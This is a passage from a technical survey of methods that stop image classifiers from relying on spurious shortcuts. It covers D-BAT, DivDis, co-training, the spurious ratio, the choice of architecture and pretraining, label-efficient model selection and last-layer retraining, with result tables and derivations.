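where α is the weight of disagreement. This is lowest at *p* = 1/(1 + α*r*), so the network keeps the right answer only while α*r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5, α = 1 gives *p* = 0.67. With α = 5, *p* is 0.29 and the network misclassifies the labelled data.

### A proof and its assumption

In 2023, Benoit and colleagues analysed the same problem on the four-quadrant task described earlier, allowing only straight boundaries through the centre of the square. The vertical line is the true rule, and the first model uses the horizontal one. To compare only the losses, they trained DivDis's second model after the first, as D-BAT does, and called this version DivDis-Seq.

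At *r* = 0, the second D-BAT model learns the vertical line, while DivDis-Seq learns a diagonal that misclassifies half the exceptions. As *r* rises, the DivDis-Seq boundary rotates until it reaches the vertical line at *r* = 0.5. At that value, D-BAT's second model is the exact opposite of the first, so it misclassifies every labelled point.

The proof of this last result assumes that models predict every label with probability exactly 0 or 1. A single unlabelled point on which the two models agree then makes D-BAT's penalty infinite. Benoit and colleagues conclude that disagreement outweighs the fit to the labelled data whatever the value of α. But if the labelled loss is cross-entropy, a model that gives a wrong label probability 1 also has an infinite loss, so the assumption alone does not determine which term dominates.

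With ordinary probabilities, the result depends on α, and Benoit and colleagues say it holds in practice if α is large enough. This dependence may explain why Pagliardini and colleagues, whose α never exceeded 1, reached 94.8% on coats and dresses with a balanced unlabelled set.

### Experiments at different ratios

Benoit and colleagues first checked the predictions on the square, using 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. Linear classifiers behaved as expected, and so did a small three-layer network, which can draw curved boundaries. At *r* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.5, D-BAT made this network misclassify some of its training data, whereas DivDis-Seq did not.

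The next experiment used MNIST-CIFAR pairs and tested on balanced data. It varied the share, *r*, of unlabelled images that kept the labelled set's pairing of digits and vehicles. D-BAT did best at *r* = 0, and both versions of DivDis did best at *r* = 0.5. Away from its best ratio, a method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. All the methods got worse as *r* rose above 0.5 and fell to chance as it approached 1. The pattern was the same when clothing replaced the vehicles.

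These figures are for the better of the trained hypotheses, so the losses arise during training. Choosing between the hypotheses more carefully could not recover them.

Tuning α hardly changed the curves either, even when the researchers chose the best value for each ratio using balanced, labelled validation data. Someone with a completely correlated dataset would rarely have such data. Larger values generally gave better accuracy. For D-BAT, a small α protects the fit to the labels but weakens the pressure on the network to stop using the digit, which it otherwise tends to use. For DivDis, α does not affect which pairs of predictions are independent.

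Even on suitable data, a loss can also fail to produce the intended disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several losses designed to make one model disagree with another are not Bayes consistent, so minimising them may not maximise disagreement even with unlimited data. The paper proposes a replacement and suggests that methods such as D-BAT could build on it. D-BAT would still depend on *r* even with a better loss for maximal disagreement.

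The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. On CelebA-CC, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, Benoit and colleagues measured these average accuracies:

| Method | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the predicted ratio, but changing *r* between 0 and 0.5 changed its accuracy by less than two points. D-BAT was no better than DivDis-Seq even at *r* = 0, where in theory it should have the advantage. Removing all the exceptions lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points. On this dataset, having exceptions in the unlabelled data mattered much more than matching the loss to their exact share.

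### Co-training without exceptions

Co-training also needs exceptions to the shortcut, although it does not reward disagreement. Jain and colleagues used balanced unlabelled portraits (*r* = 0.5) in their CelebA experiment, where hair colour is the shortcut for gender. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 blond women and 2,000 non-blond men, which gives *r* = 1.

| Network | Labelled data only | With unlabelled data, *r* = 0.5 | With unlabelled data, *r* = 1 |
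|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, self-training | 69.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| BagNet, co-training | 69.4% | 91.4% | 76.5% |
| Canny, self-training | 80.9% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Canny, co-training | 80.9% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| Standard, taught through co-training | 67.1% | 92.0% | 78.5% |

When the unlabelled data contained no exceptions to the hair-colour rule, co-training raised the BagNet texture network's accuracy by 7 points instead of 22. Jain and colleagues attribute this remaining gain to the Canny shape network's mistakes. That network cannot detect hair colour, so it mislabels some portraits that the hair-colour rule would classify correctly, and the BagNet cannot fit all the pseudo-labels by hair colour alone. The wrong labels discourage the BagNet from relying on hair colour a little, though less than real exceptions would, and they do not teach it which features are right.

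The final standard network reached 78.5%, below the 80.9% of a Canny network trained on the labelled portraits alone. The standard network starts from new random weights and receives the full colour image. Hair colour predicts nearly all of its training labels, so it can learn the shortcut again. If the unlabelled data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, it is better to skip this last step and keep the shape network, which reached 82.2% after co-training.

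Jain and colleagues did not test any ratio between 0.5 and 1, though many real collections probably fall in that range. A rough calculation suggests that a few per cent of exceptions may not be enough. The calculation assumes that the shape network correctly labels 77% of the exceptions and 95% of the other portraits, which is close to the rates Jain and colleagues measured for a standard network trained on a shape network's pseudo-labels.

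At *r* = 0.5, pseudo-labels that correctly contradict the shortcut make up 38.5% of the total, and those that wrongly contradict it make up 2.5%. At *r* = 0.95, the shares are 3.9% and 4.8%, so most of the pseudo-labels that contradict the shortcut would be wrong.

### When exceptions make a student worse

Diversification and co-training work best when the labelled and unlabelled data contain different shares of exceptions. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a student improves less on its teacher when the shares differ.

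The BagNet's self-training results help explain this. Its accuracy stayed at about 69% when the unlabelled portraits contained no exceptions, but fell to 64.9% when half of them were exceptions. According to Jain and colleagues, the network labelled the exceptions by hair colour, and training on those wrong labels suppressed the other features it had learned.

The same happens in the cow and camel example if a teacher classifies by the background. At *r* = 1, the training data are ambiguous because the animal rule and the background rule both fit all of the teacher's pseudo-labels. Adding exceptions until *r* = 0.5 makes the data clearly favour the shortcut, since the background rule still fits all the pseudo-labels while the animal rule fits only half.

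The teacher that Liu and colleagues study is less extreme, but if it has learned from few exceptions, it is least reliable on the images the student has to learn from. Exceptions did help the student when the teacher's own labels were balanced.

Exceptions are therefore useful if some network labels them correctly, as the shape network did in co-training. They are also useful if no network's answers are treated as the truth, as in diversification, where the exceptions only separate the candidate rules and other information is used later to choose between them. For a user with a single teacher trained on skewed labels, Liu and colleagues' results support using unlabelled data with a similar skew. This makes the student better than its teacher, but it does not ensure that either has stopped using the shortcut.

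### Unlabelled data that is easy to recognise

Even with a suitable ratio, if the unlabelled images differ from the labelled ones in some other obvious way, that difference can become the new shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warn about.

Suppose a camera printed the date in a corner of every unlabelled photograph but none of the labelled ones. The second network can learn to follow the background when there is no date and give the opposite answer when there is one. It then fits every label and disagrees with the first network on every unlabelled photograph, without using the animal.

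On a balanced unlabelled set, this trick has a D-BAT penalty of 0.02 when both networks are 99% confident, compared with 1.97 for the animal rule. It is right on a fraction 1 − *r* of new photographs with the date. At *r* = 0 it would be right on all of them, so testing on more images from the same camera, with the same ratio, would not reveal the problem. A balanced test would reveal it because accuracy would fall to 50%.

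DivDis is less vulnerable to this problem because its loss does not reward complete disagreement. However, a head could still use the date and some other irrelevant detail to reverse the background rule on half of the photographs, which would make the two heads' predictions independent.

Unlabelled images can help even when they are quite different from the labelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled images that contained none of the classes in the task. For the car and truck task, they placed the digits above images of frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes. The spurious ratio has no meaning for such images because they have no correct label in this task.

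| Task | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled images with the same classes | D-BAT, unlabelled images with other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress, below a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, below a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

Most of the benefit remained on the easier clothing task, but about two-thirds of it disappeared on the vehicle task. Networks trained to classify coloured digits from 0 to 4, with randomly coloured digits from 5 to 9 as unlabelled data, improved from 27.1% to 90.1%. On Office-Home, using artworks as the unlabelled images brought no gain for a single network. Images without the right classes may therefore be a substitute when nothing better is available, but how much they help depends on the task.

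A user can reduce the risk of a new shortcut by collecting both sets with the same equipment and processing them in the same way. A useful check is to train a small classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled images of the same kind, such as cows on grass. Comparing the whole sets would be misleading, because the classifier could separate them by detecting the exceptions that diversification requires.

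### Estimating the ratio and choosing a method

Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of *r*, or collecting unlabelled data with a chosen ratio, but they do not say how to estimate *r*. The simplest way is to label a random sample of the unlabelled images and count how often the spurious rule is right. If the shortcut is unknown, an ordinary network trained on the labelled data can replace the rule, though its accuracy on the sample will usually overstate *r* if it also uses the true feature.

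With *n* labels, the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). At *r* = 0.5, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 0.5 from 0.25. High ratios need larger samples because a small one may contain no exceptions. The chance of this in a sample of 50 is 8% at *r* = 0.95 and 61% at *r* = 0.99.

Examples that contradict the shortcut should be counted separately for each class. In the CelebA test set that Jain and colleagues used, the hair-colour rule is right 50.2% of the time overall, which looks balanced, but it is right for 98% of the men and only 20% of the women. A collection with this mixture would contain very little information about blond men.

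Raising *r* is easier than lowering it. If the shortcut and the label are completely correlated in the labelled set, a user can raise *r* by adding labelled images, without their labels, to the unlabelled set. For *m* unlabelled images with *r* below 0.5, adding (1 − 2*r*)*m* labelled images brings the ratio to 0.5. With 1,000 photographs and *r* = 0.2, that means adding 600. This should make low-ratio data suitable for DivDis, as long as the labelled and unlabelled images look alike.

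Lowering *r* means finding more examples that contradict the shortcut, and variety probably matters more than quantity. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested invariant learning, which looks for features that predict the label equally well across several labelled datasets. In its synthetic experiments, making the datasets more different from one another helped more than increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000. The paper did not cover disagreement methods, but adding a thousand more images of cows on grass would not help those methods separate the animal from the background either.

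The following choices fit the results for two-class tasks, although no experiment has compared all these methods across the whole range.

| Estimated *r* | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | D-BAT, or DivDis after raising *r* to 0.5 |
| Around 0.5 | DivDis, or co-training if one view hides the shortcut |
| Clearly above 0.5, with a fair number of exceptions | Co-training if one view hides the shortcut; otherwise ACE |
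| Close to 1 | Collect exceptions first; until then, use a network that cannot detect the shortcut |

ACE, which makes heads disagree on only some images, needs a lower limit on the share of exceptions. That share is 1 − *r*, so the same labelled sample can be used to estimate it. Setting the limit too high harms ACE, so it is safer to choose a value below the best estimate. If 30 of 100 sampled images are exceptions, the true share probably lies between 21% and 39%, so a limit of about 20% would be a sensible start.

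## Choosing the architecture, the pretraining and the number of models

Suitable unlabelled data allows two networks to disagree usefully, but does not ensure that they will. Many rules fit the labelled images and disagree with the shortcut on the unlabelled ones, but most are useless. Benoit and colleagues showed with a counting argument, a proof and several experiments that a network's architecture and pretraining largely determine which of these rules it learns.

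### Why disagreement is not enough

A sufficiently flexible network can fit the labelled images and still give the unlabelled ones any labels. With *q* classes and *n* unlabelled images, there are *q<sup>n</sup>* possible labellings. Ten images and two classes give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 labellings, of which only 11 are right on at least nine images. For the 600,030 unlabelled images in Camelyon17, which also has two classes, the number of labellings has more than 180,000 digits.

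Lee and colleagues compare rules only by their predictions on the unlabelled set, which reduces an infinite set of functions to a finite set of labellings. That set is still far too large for even thousands of heads to cover.

Making the hypotheses very different from each other does not solve this. Benoit and colleagues state in their second proposition that for *n* unlabelled images and two classes, there is a set of 2*n* − 1 hypotheses (seven for four images) in which any two agree on at most half of the images, yet none is right on more than half.

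| Hypothesis | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Opposite of background | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Always "cow" | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Always "camel" | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Animal on grass, opposite on sand | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Animal on sand, opposite on grass | wrong | right | right | wrong |
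| Opposite of animal | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The proof starts from a Hadamard code, a list of 2*n* strings of *n* zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so we can choose a flip that turns one string into the true labels. The other 2*n* − 1 strings then differ from the true labels in at least half of the positions. Hadamard codes exist for lengths such as 4, 8 and 16 but not 10, so the proof does not cover every *n*. A similar result holds when the number of classes is a prime *q* and *n* is a power of *q*. For example, with three classes and nine images, 26 mutually diverse hypotheses can all have accuracies of at most one third.

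The proposition shows that such sets exist, but not that training will find them. In the example, every hypothesis except the background rule classifies the labelled cows on grass and camels on sand correctly but misclassifies an unlabelled one. A network can do this only if it can distinguish labelled images from unlabelled ones. If it classifies similar images the same way, the animal rule is the only one that fits the labels and agrees with the background rule on at most half of the four images. Disagreement finds the right rule here with the help of this inductive bias.

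### Ten networks on two datasets

To measure how much this bias matters, Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture (ResNet-50 or the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and pretraining. Two networks started from random weights, and the other eight were pretrained on ImageNet. The "supervised" networks learned from ImageNet's labels, and the "robust" one also trained on adversarial examples. The remaining five learned from the images alone.

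The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home. The D-BAT figures are for the second network, and the DivDis figures are for the better of two heads.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
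| ViT, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
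| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

D-BAT lost 10.5 points on Waterbirds-CC and 17.3 on Office-Home when it used the second-best network instead of the best. DivDis lost 21.1 and 14.8 points, respectively. The supervised ResNet-50 was the best network on Waterbirds-CC, while the supervised transformer was the best on Office-Home.

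ImageNet accuracy predicted these results poorly. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after further training but was not the best choice in any of the four comparisons. The DINO transformer ranked third on ImageNet, yet DivDis almost completely failed with it on both datasets.

A network's accuracy after ordinary training on the task did not reliably predict its accuracy after diversification either. The two supervised networks had similar worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds-CC before diversification, at 30.1% and 33.1%. DivDis then raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 70.5% but lowered the transformer's to 22.7%.

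On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered much more than diversification. The supervised transformer reached 75.9% with ordinary training, well above anything the other nine networks achieved with either method. D-BAT raised this by 3.3 points, and DivDis lowered it by 5.2.

Both winners were pretrained on ImageNet's labels, which cover many kinds of bird and household object. This may have given them useful features for these two tasks, so the ranking might not hold for chest X-rays. The comparison also leaves out many newer encoders. Some results varied widely between the three runs. For example, DivDis with MoCo-v2 had a standard deviation of 10.3 points on Waterbirds-CC. Benoit and colleagues also turned off DivDis's image alterations and used a different copy of Waterbirds than Lee and colleagues did. These changes may explain why their best DivDis result is below the original 82.4%.

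A separate experiment on Waterbirds changed only the pretraining of a ResNet-50. Supervised pretraining raised D-BAT's worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% and DivDis's from 28.9% to 81.3%.

### More hypotheses bring little

Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more hypotheses can compensate for not knowing which network is best, using the second-best network for each method and dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the best hypothesis found so far for D-BAT and of the best head for DivDis.

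| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

No row came close to the result of the best network with only two hypotheses. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth networks each scored about 45%, worse than the second. Adding hypotheses also did not make up for an unsuitable spurious ratio in the MNIST-CIFAR experiments.

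DivDis's best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC fell as the number of heads grew to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the loss becomes hard to optimise because it averages over all pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so one pair that makes identical predictions barely affects the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. They did not test D-BAT with so many networks because it would have taken too much compute.

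More heads can help when the model can learn few rules. On the four-quadrant task, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads, which covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the labels. A deep network's boundaries can be far more complicated, so 20 heads cover much less of what it could learn.

Adding networks may also be worthwhile if the user combines their predictions instead of choosing a single network. Pagliardini and colleagues tested ensembles of up to five networks on Waterbirds and Office-Home, and the ensembles trained with D-BAT did better than ordinary ensembles. This is consistent with the results above, because an ensemble can improve even if no new member is better than the best existing one.

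### When the better architecture changes

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every input to every unit in its first layer, with ResNet18, a convolutional network. Changing only the unlabelled images reversed the ranking of the two networks.

The task was to divide CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. Airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer formed one group, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks the other. The researchers built the data in four steps:

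1. They took two artificial ways of dividing the images, one easier for an MLP to learn and the other easier for a ResNet18. Each was also easier for its network than the true division.
2. They selected about 12,000 labelled images on which both artificial rules gave the true label, so that each rule was a perfect shortcut.
3. They trained both networks on these images and used their predictions on the remaining images to refine the two shortcuts. Each shortcut then closely matched what its network learns from the labels.
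4. They assembled two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images. In each set, one shortcut was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

They then ran D-BAT with two hypotheses and tested on new images selected in the same way as the unlabelled ones.

| Unlabelled set | MLP's shortcut is right | ResNet18's shortcut is right | Accuracy with MLP | Accuracy with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
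| First | 0% | 50% | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT does best at a spurious ratio of 0. The first set has this ratio for the MLP, and the second has it for the ResNet18. When the researchers moved gradually from one set to the other, one architecture's accuracy fell steadily to near chance while the other's rose.

The same experiment with a vision transformer and a ResNet18 gave a smaller reversal. The transformer scored 76.4% to the ResNet18's 58.1% on the set that suited the transformer, and 68.1% to 79.0% on the other.

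These cases are deliberately extreme, and a natural dataset is unlikely to favour one architecture so strongly. The networks may also have scored highly without recognising the true classes, since the exact opposite of the first network's shortcut would score 100% on the matching test set. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to depend on the data similarly but did not test this.

The spurious ratio therefore depends on the network as well as the unlabelled images. The same images had a ratio of 0 for one network and 0.5 for the other, because the networks learned different shortcuts. A user who estimates the ratio from an ordinary network's predictions should estimate it again after changing the architecture.

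### When no efficient method can find the rule

Research on invariant learning, which compares several labelled datasets, raises a more basic question: whether any practical algorithm could find the right rule.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial linear rule holds across datasets, even when there are only two. The problem stays hard even when the data uniquely determine the right features.

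*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes tasks in which an exhaustive search would find the right feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm could. This result assumes that a related problem, finding a few predictive features hidden among many, is computationally hard. In simulations inspired by these tasks, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

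The paper also gives conditions for success when the features follow a normal distribution and the true rule is linear. The datasets must differ in how the spurious features relate to the label, and these differences must cover every spurious direction. The number of examples needed from each dataset is then proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*)/(*E*γ²),

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input, *k* the number that the true features occupy, *E* the number of datasets, and γ a measure of how much the spurious relationships differ between them. Reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the requirement 36-fold. If the spurious relationships are identical in every dataset, even unlimited data cannot identify the true features. Unlabelled images without exceptions limit disagreement methods in the same way.

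Efficient or nearly efficient methods can succeed if the problem has at least one of these kinds of structure:

- The true rule uses only a few features.
- A matrix that compares the datasets clearly separates true from spurious directions.
- The spurious features' correlations with the label change between datasets, while those of the true features stay the same.
- True and spurious features are uncorrelated within each dataset.

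According to the paper, Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits approximately meet the third condition. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can remove subtler shortcuts. The hardness results concern specially constructed worst cases with several labelled datasets, so they do not prove that DivDis or D-BAT will fail on any particular task.

### Practical networks are not arbitrary

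Pagliardini and colleagues, who developed D-BAT, did not expect disagreement to work without an inductive bias. They aim for a "diverse yet simple set of hypotheses", in which the right rule may be one of the simplest few but not the very simplest. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that only one head in DivDis can represent the simplest solution, so the others must find something else.

Research on ordinary training supports this defence. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks generalise because their preference for simple functions offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Weakening that preference even modestly can greatly reduce performance, while too strong a preference makes complex functions hard to find. Most of the 1,024 labelings in the counting example would therefore be very unlikely outcomes of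 training.

Benoit and colleagues found direct evidence that diversification keeps this preference. They used each hypothesis to label images, trained two new networks on those labels from different starting weights, and measured how often the two agreed on other images. Agreement is high when the labels follow a pattern that this kind of network learns easily. On a CIFAR-10 task with a planted shortcut, agreement was 83% for the true rule, 82% for D-BAT's hypotheses and 81% for those of DivDis, compared with 63% for a rule with random labels outside the training set.

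However, the same hypotheses were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The networks had found orderly, easily learned rules that only weakly predicted the true label. The DivDis result is more informative, because the unlabelled data had the balanced ratio that suits DivDis.

Under this defence, diversification does not have to search among all possible labelings, but disagreement alone is not enough to find the true rule. That rule must also be among the first few that the chosen network would learn.

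### What to choose

For a fixed budget, these results favour training two hypotheses on each of several different pretrained networks over training many hypotheses on one network. Four networks with two hypotheses each are more likely to produce a good candidate than eight heads on a single network. It makes sense to include both convolutional networks and transformers, and at least one network whose pretraining covered similar objects. Training from random weights did badly in every test on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home.

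Published results can help narrow the search if they come from a similar task. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the user's problem.

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, though they did not test this. The idea suits D-BAT, which already trains separate networks, better than DivDis, whose heads share most of their layers. It would also let a user pair an ordinary network with a restricted one, such as a network that receives only edge maps.

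The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests how mixed architectures might help. With the first unlabelled set, an MLP could be the first network and a ResNet18 the second. The MLP's shortcut is always wrong on that set, so D-BAT would train the ResNet18 towards the true labels. The ResNet18's shortcut agrees with the MLP's on half of the images, so D-BAT would penalise it too. If the ResNet18 came first, its shortcut would be right on half of the images, and full disagreement with it would produce many wrong labels. The first network should therefore be one whose shortcut the unlabelled data usually contradict, and the second should be able to learn the true rule well.

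If no suitable unlabelled data are available, changing the training procedure may be an alternative. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) criticises disagreement methods for requiring a particular test distribution, which may not be known in advance. The thesis instead tries to make ordinary training extract more features from the labelled data. This approach also depends on the task, as the author found language modelling too difficult for the assumptions behind the thesis's earlier methods to hold.

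## Picking the final model and checking it

Diversification produces several hypotheses that all fit the labelled data, and the user then has to pick one. Co-training avoids this step by training a single final network, but the user still has to check that network for the shortcut.

### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the choice

No calculation that uses only the photographs and their labels can determine which head is right. Suppose one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background. Both classify every labelled photograph correctly, but they give opposite answers for a cow on sand. If the person who labelled the photographs had been naming the backgrounds instead of the animals, the photographs and labels would be exactly the same, but the background head would be the right one.

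A rule such as "prefer the simpler head" would break the tie, but often by choosing the head that relies on the shortcut. The choice needs outside information, such as the true label of a disputed image or knowledge of which part of the image matters.

### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues propose three methods for DivDis. In active querying, a person labels the images on which the heads differ most. The method scores each unlabelled image *x* by

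Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> |*f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)|,

where *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the prediction of head *i*. The person labels the *m* images with the highest scores, and the head that is right on most of them wins.

In random querying, the person labels a random sample instead. This can happen before training, because the sample does not depend on the heads. However, many of the labels go to images on which the heads agree, and those labels do not help to choose between the heads. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying found it with 32.

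The third method needs no new labels. It uses Grad-CAM to map the image areas that most influenced each head. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, these maps differed between the heads even on a labelled image, where both heads gave the same answer. Someone who knows that the photograph matters can therefore choose a head using the maps for a single image. If a dataset already includes outlines of its objects, a program could compare the maps with those outlines.

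Inspection works best when the shortcut and the true feature are in different parts of the image. A colour tint covers the whole object, so a map that highlights a ship does not show whether the head used its shape or its tint.

### How many labels the choice takes

For random querying, Lee and colleagues prove that

*m* = 2(log 2*N* − log δ)/Δ²

labels are enough to pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best, and the logarithms are natural. The proof limits the chance that any head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2. If none is, the best head also has the lowest measured error.

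With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 36 labels. Increasing the number of heads to 64 raises this only to 63, but reducing the gap to 0.1 raises it to 877. When the gap is small, a wrong choice also does less harm, since the second-best head is nearly as good.

The bound is conservative. In a task with two classes, exactly one of the two heads is right about each image they disagree on, so each label counts as a vote for one head. The table shows the chance that the better head wins if the labelled images are a random sample of those disagreements.

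| Better head is right on | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of disputed images | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 60% of disputed images | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 |

For example, suppose the better head is right on 90% of the images where the heads disagree. With labels for three of these images, it is chosen if it is right on at least two, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If the heads disagree on half of all images, labeling about six random images will yield three disputed ones. The gap in error rate between the heads is then 0.4, and the general bound would give 63 labels for the same chance of success.

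Active querying saves the most labels when exceptions are rare. If the heads disagree on 5% of images, it takes about 60 random labels to get three useful ones.

However, the images with the greatest disagreement are not a random sample. If they all show cows on sand, a head that predicts "cow" too often could be selected. A safer method is to sample at random from the images the heads disagree on, taking half from those that head 1 labels "cow" and half from those that head 2 labels "cow".

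### Whether the labels would do more elsewhere

The same labels could instead be used to train a network. Lee and colleagues compared these uses on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, with between 4 and 128 labelled images from the target data. One alternative added labelled exceptions to ordinary training. The other, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains an ordinary network and then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. DivDis with 4 labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128.

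Only DivDis also used unlabelled target images, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the labels. On Waterbirds-CC, half of these images contradicted the shortcut. DFR needed a background label as well as a bird label for each image it used. The result supports DivDis when labels are scarce and there are plenty of unlabelled images that contradict the shortcut. Choosing between two trained heads requires only one yes-or-no answer, whereas retraining a layer requires estimating many weights.

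Using labels to choose between the heads doesn't improve either head, though. When Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis with a supervised vision transformer on Waterbirds-CC, even the better head had a worst-group accuracy of only 22.7%. If neither head does well on the disputed images, further labels are more useful for training than for choosing between the heads.

Chew and Wang (2026) argue in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that simply adding new labelled examples to a large labelled set may achieve little. They started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 100 at a time, so the first batch made up about 2% of the training set. A large network can memorise so few exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

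Their method, CAML, keeps the new examples separate. In the first round it minimises

*L*<sub>old</sub>(θ) + *L*<sub>new</sub>(θ − η∇*L*<sub>old</sub>(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, η is a step size, and *L*<sub>old</sub> and *L*<sub>new</sub> are the losses on the old and new examples. The second term measures the error on the new examples after one training step on the old ones. It therefore favours weights from which learning on the old examples also helps with the exceptions. Later rounds build on the loss from earlier ones, which makes each training step more expensive.

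With 500 new labels, CAML reached 68.8% accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR exceptions, compared with 41.0% when the same number of labels was added in the usual way. On Waterbirds, the gain was as large as 30 points. These gains depended on finding informative examples. When the new examples were random, the gain on MNIST-CIFAR was only about four points.

### Using disagreement to find exceptions

If the available data include some exceptions, disagreement can help find them for retraining instead of helping to choose between finished models. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) developed SELF (selective last-layer finetuning) for this purpose in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. SELF compares a fully trained network with a copy saved early in training. A person labels the held-out examples on which the two differ most, and SELF finetunes the last layer of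 the full network on those examples, with the classes balanced.

The table gives worst-group accuracies. In the CivilComments dataset, a model has to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as a religion.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer adjusted on random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
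| SELF, using disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, using group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF nearly matched DFR with less than 3% of the held-out class labels, and sometimes with as few as 20 labels. Choosing examples at random instead of by disagreement worked almost as well on Waterbirds, where half of the held-out images contradict the shortcut anyway, and slightly better on CivilComments. On CelebA, the results of random selection varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points compared with 0.9 for SELF. Disagreement helped most clearly on MultiNLI.

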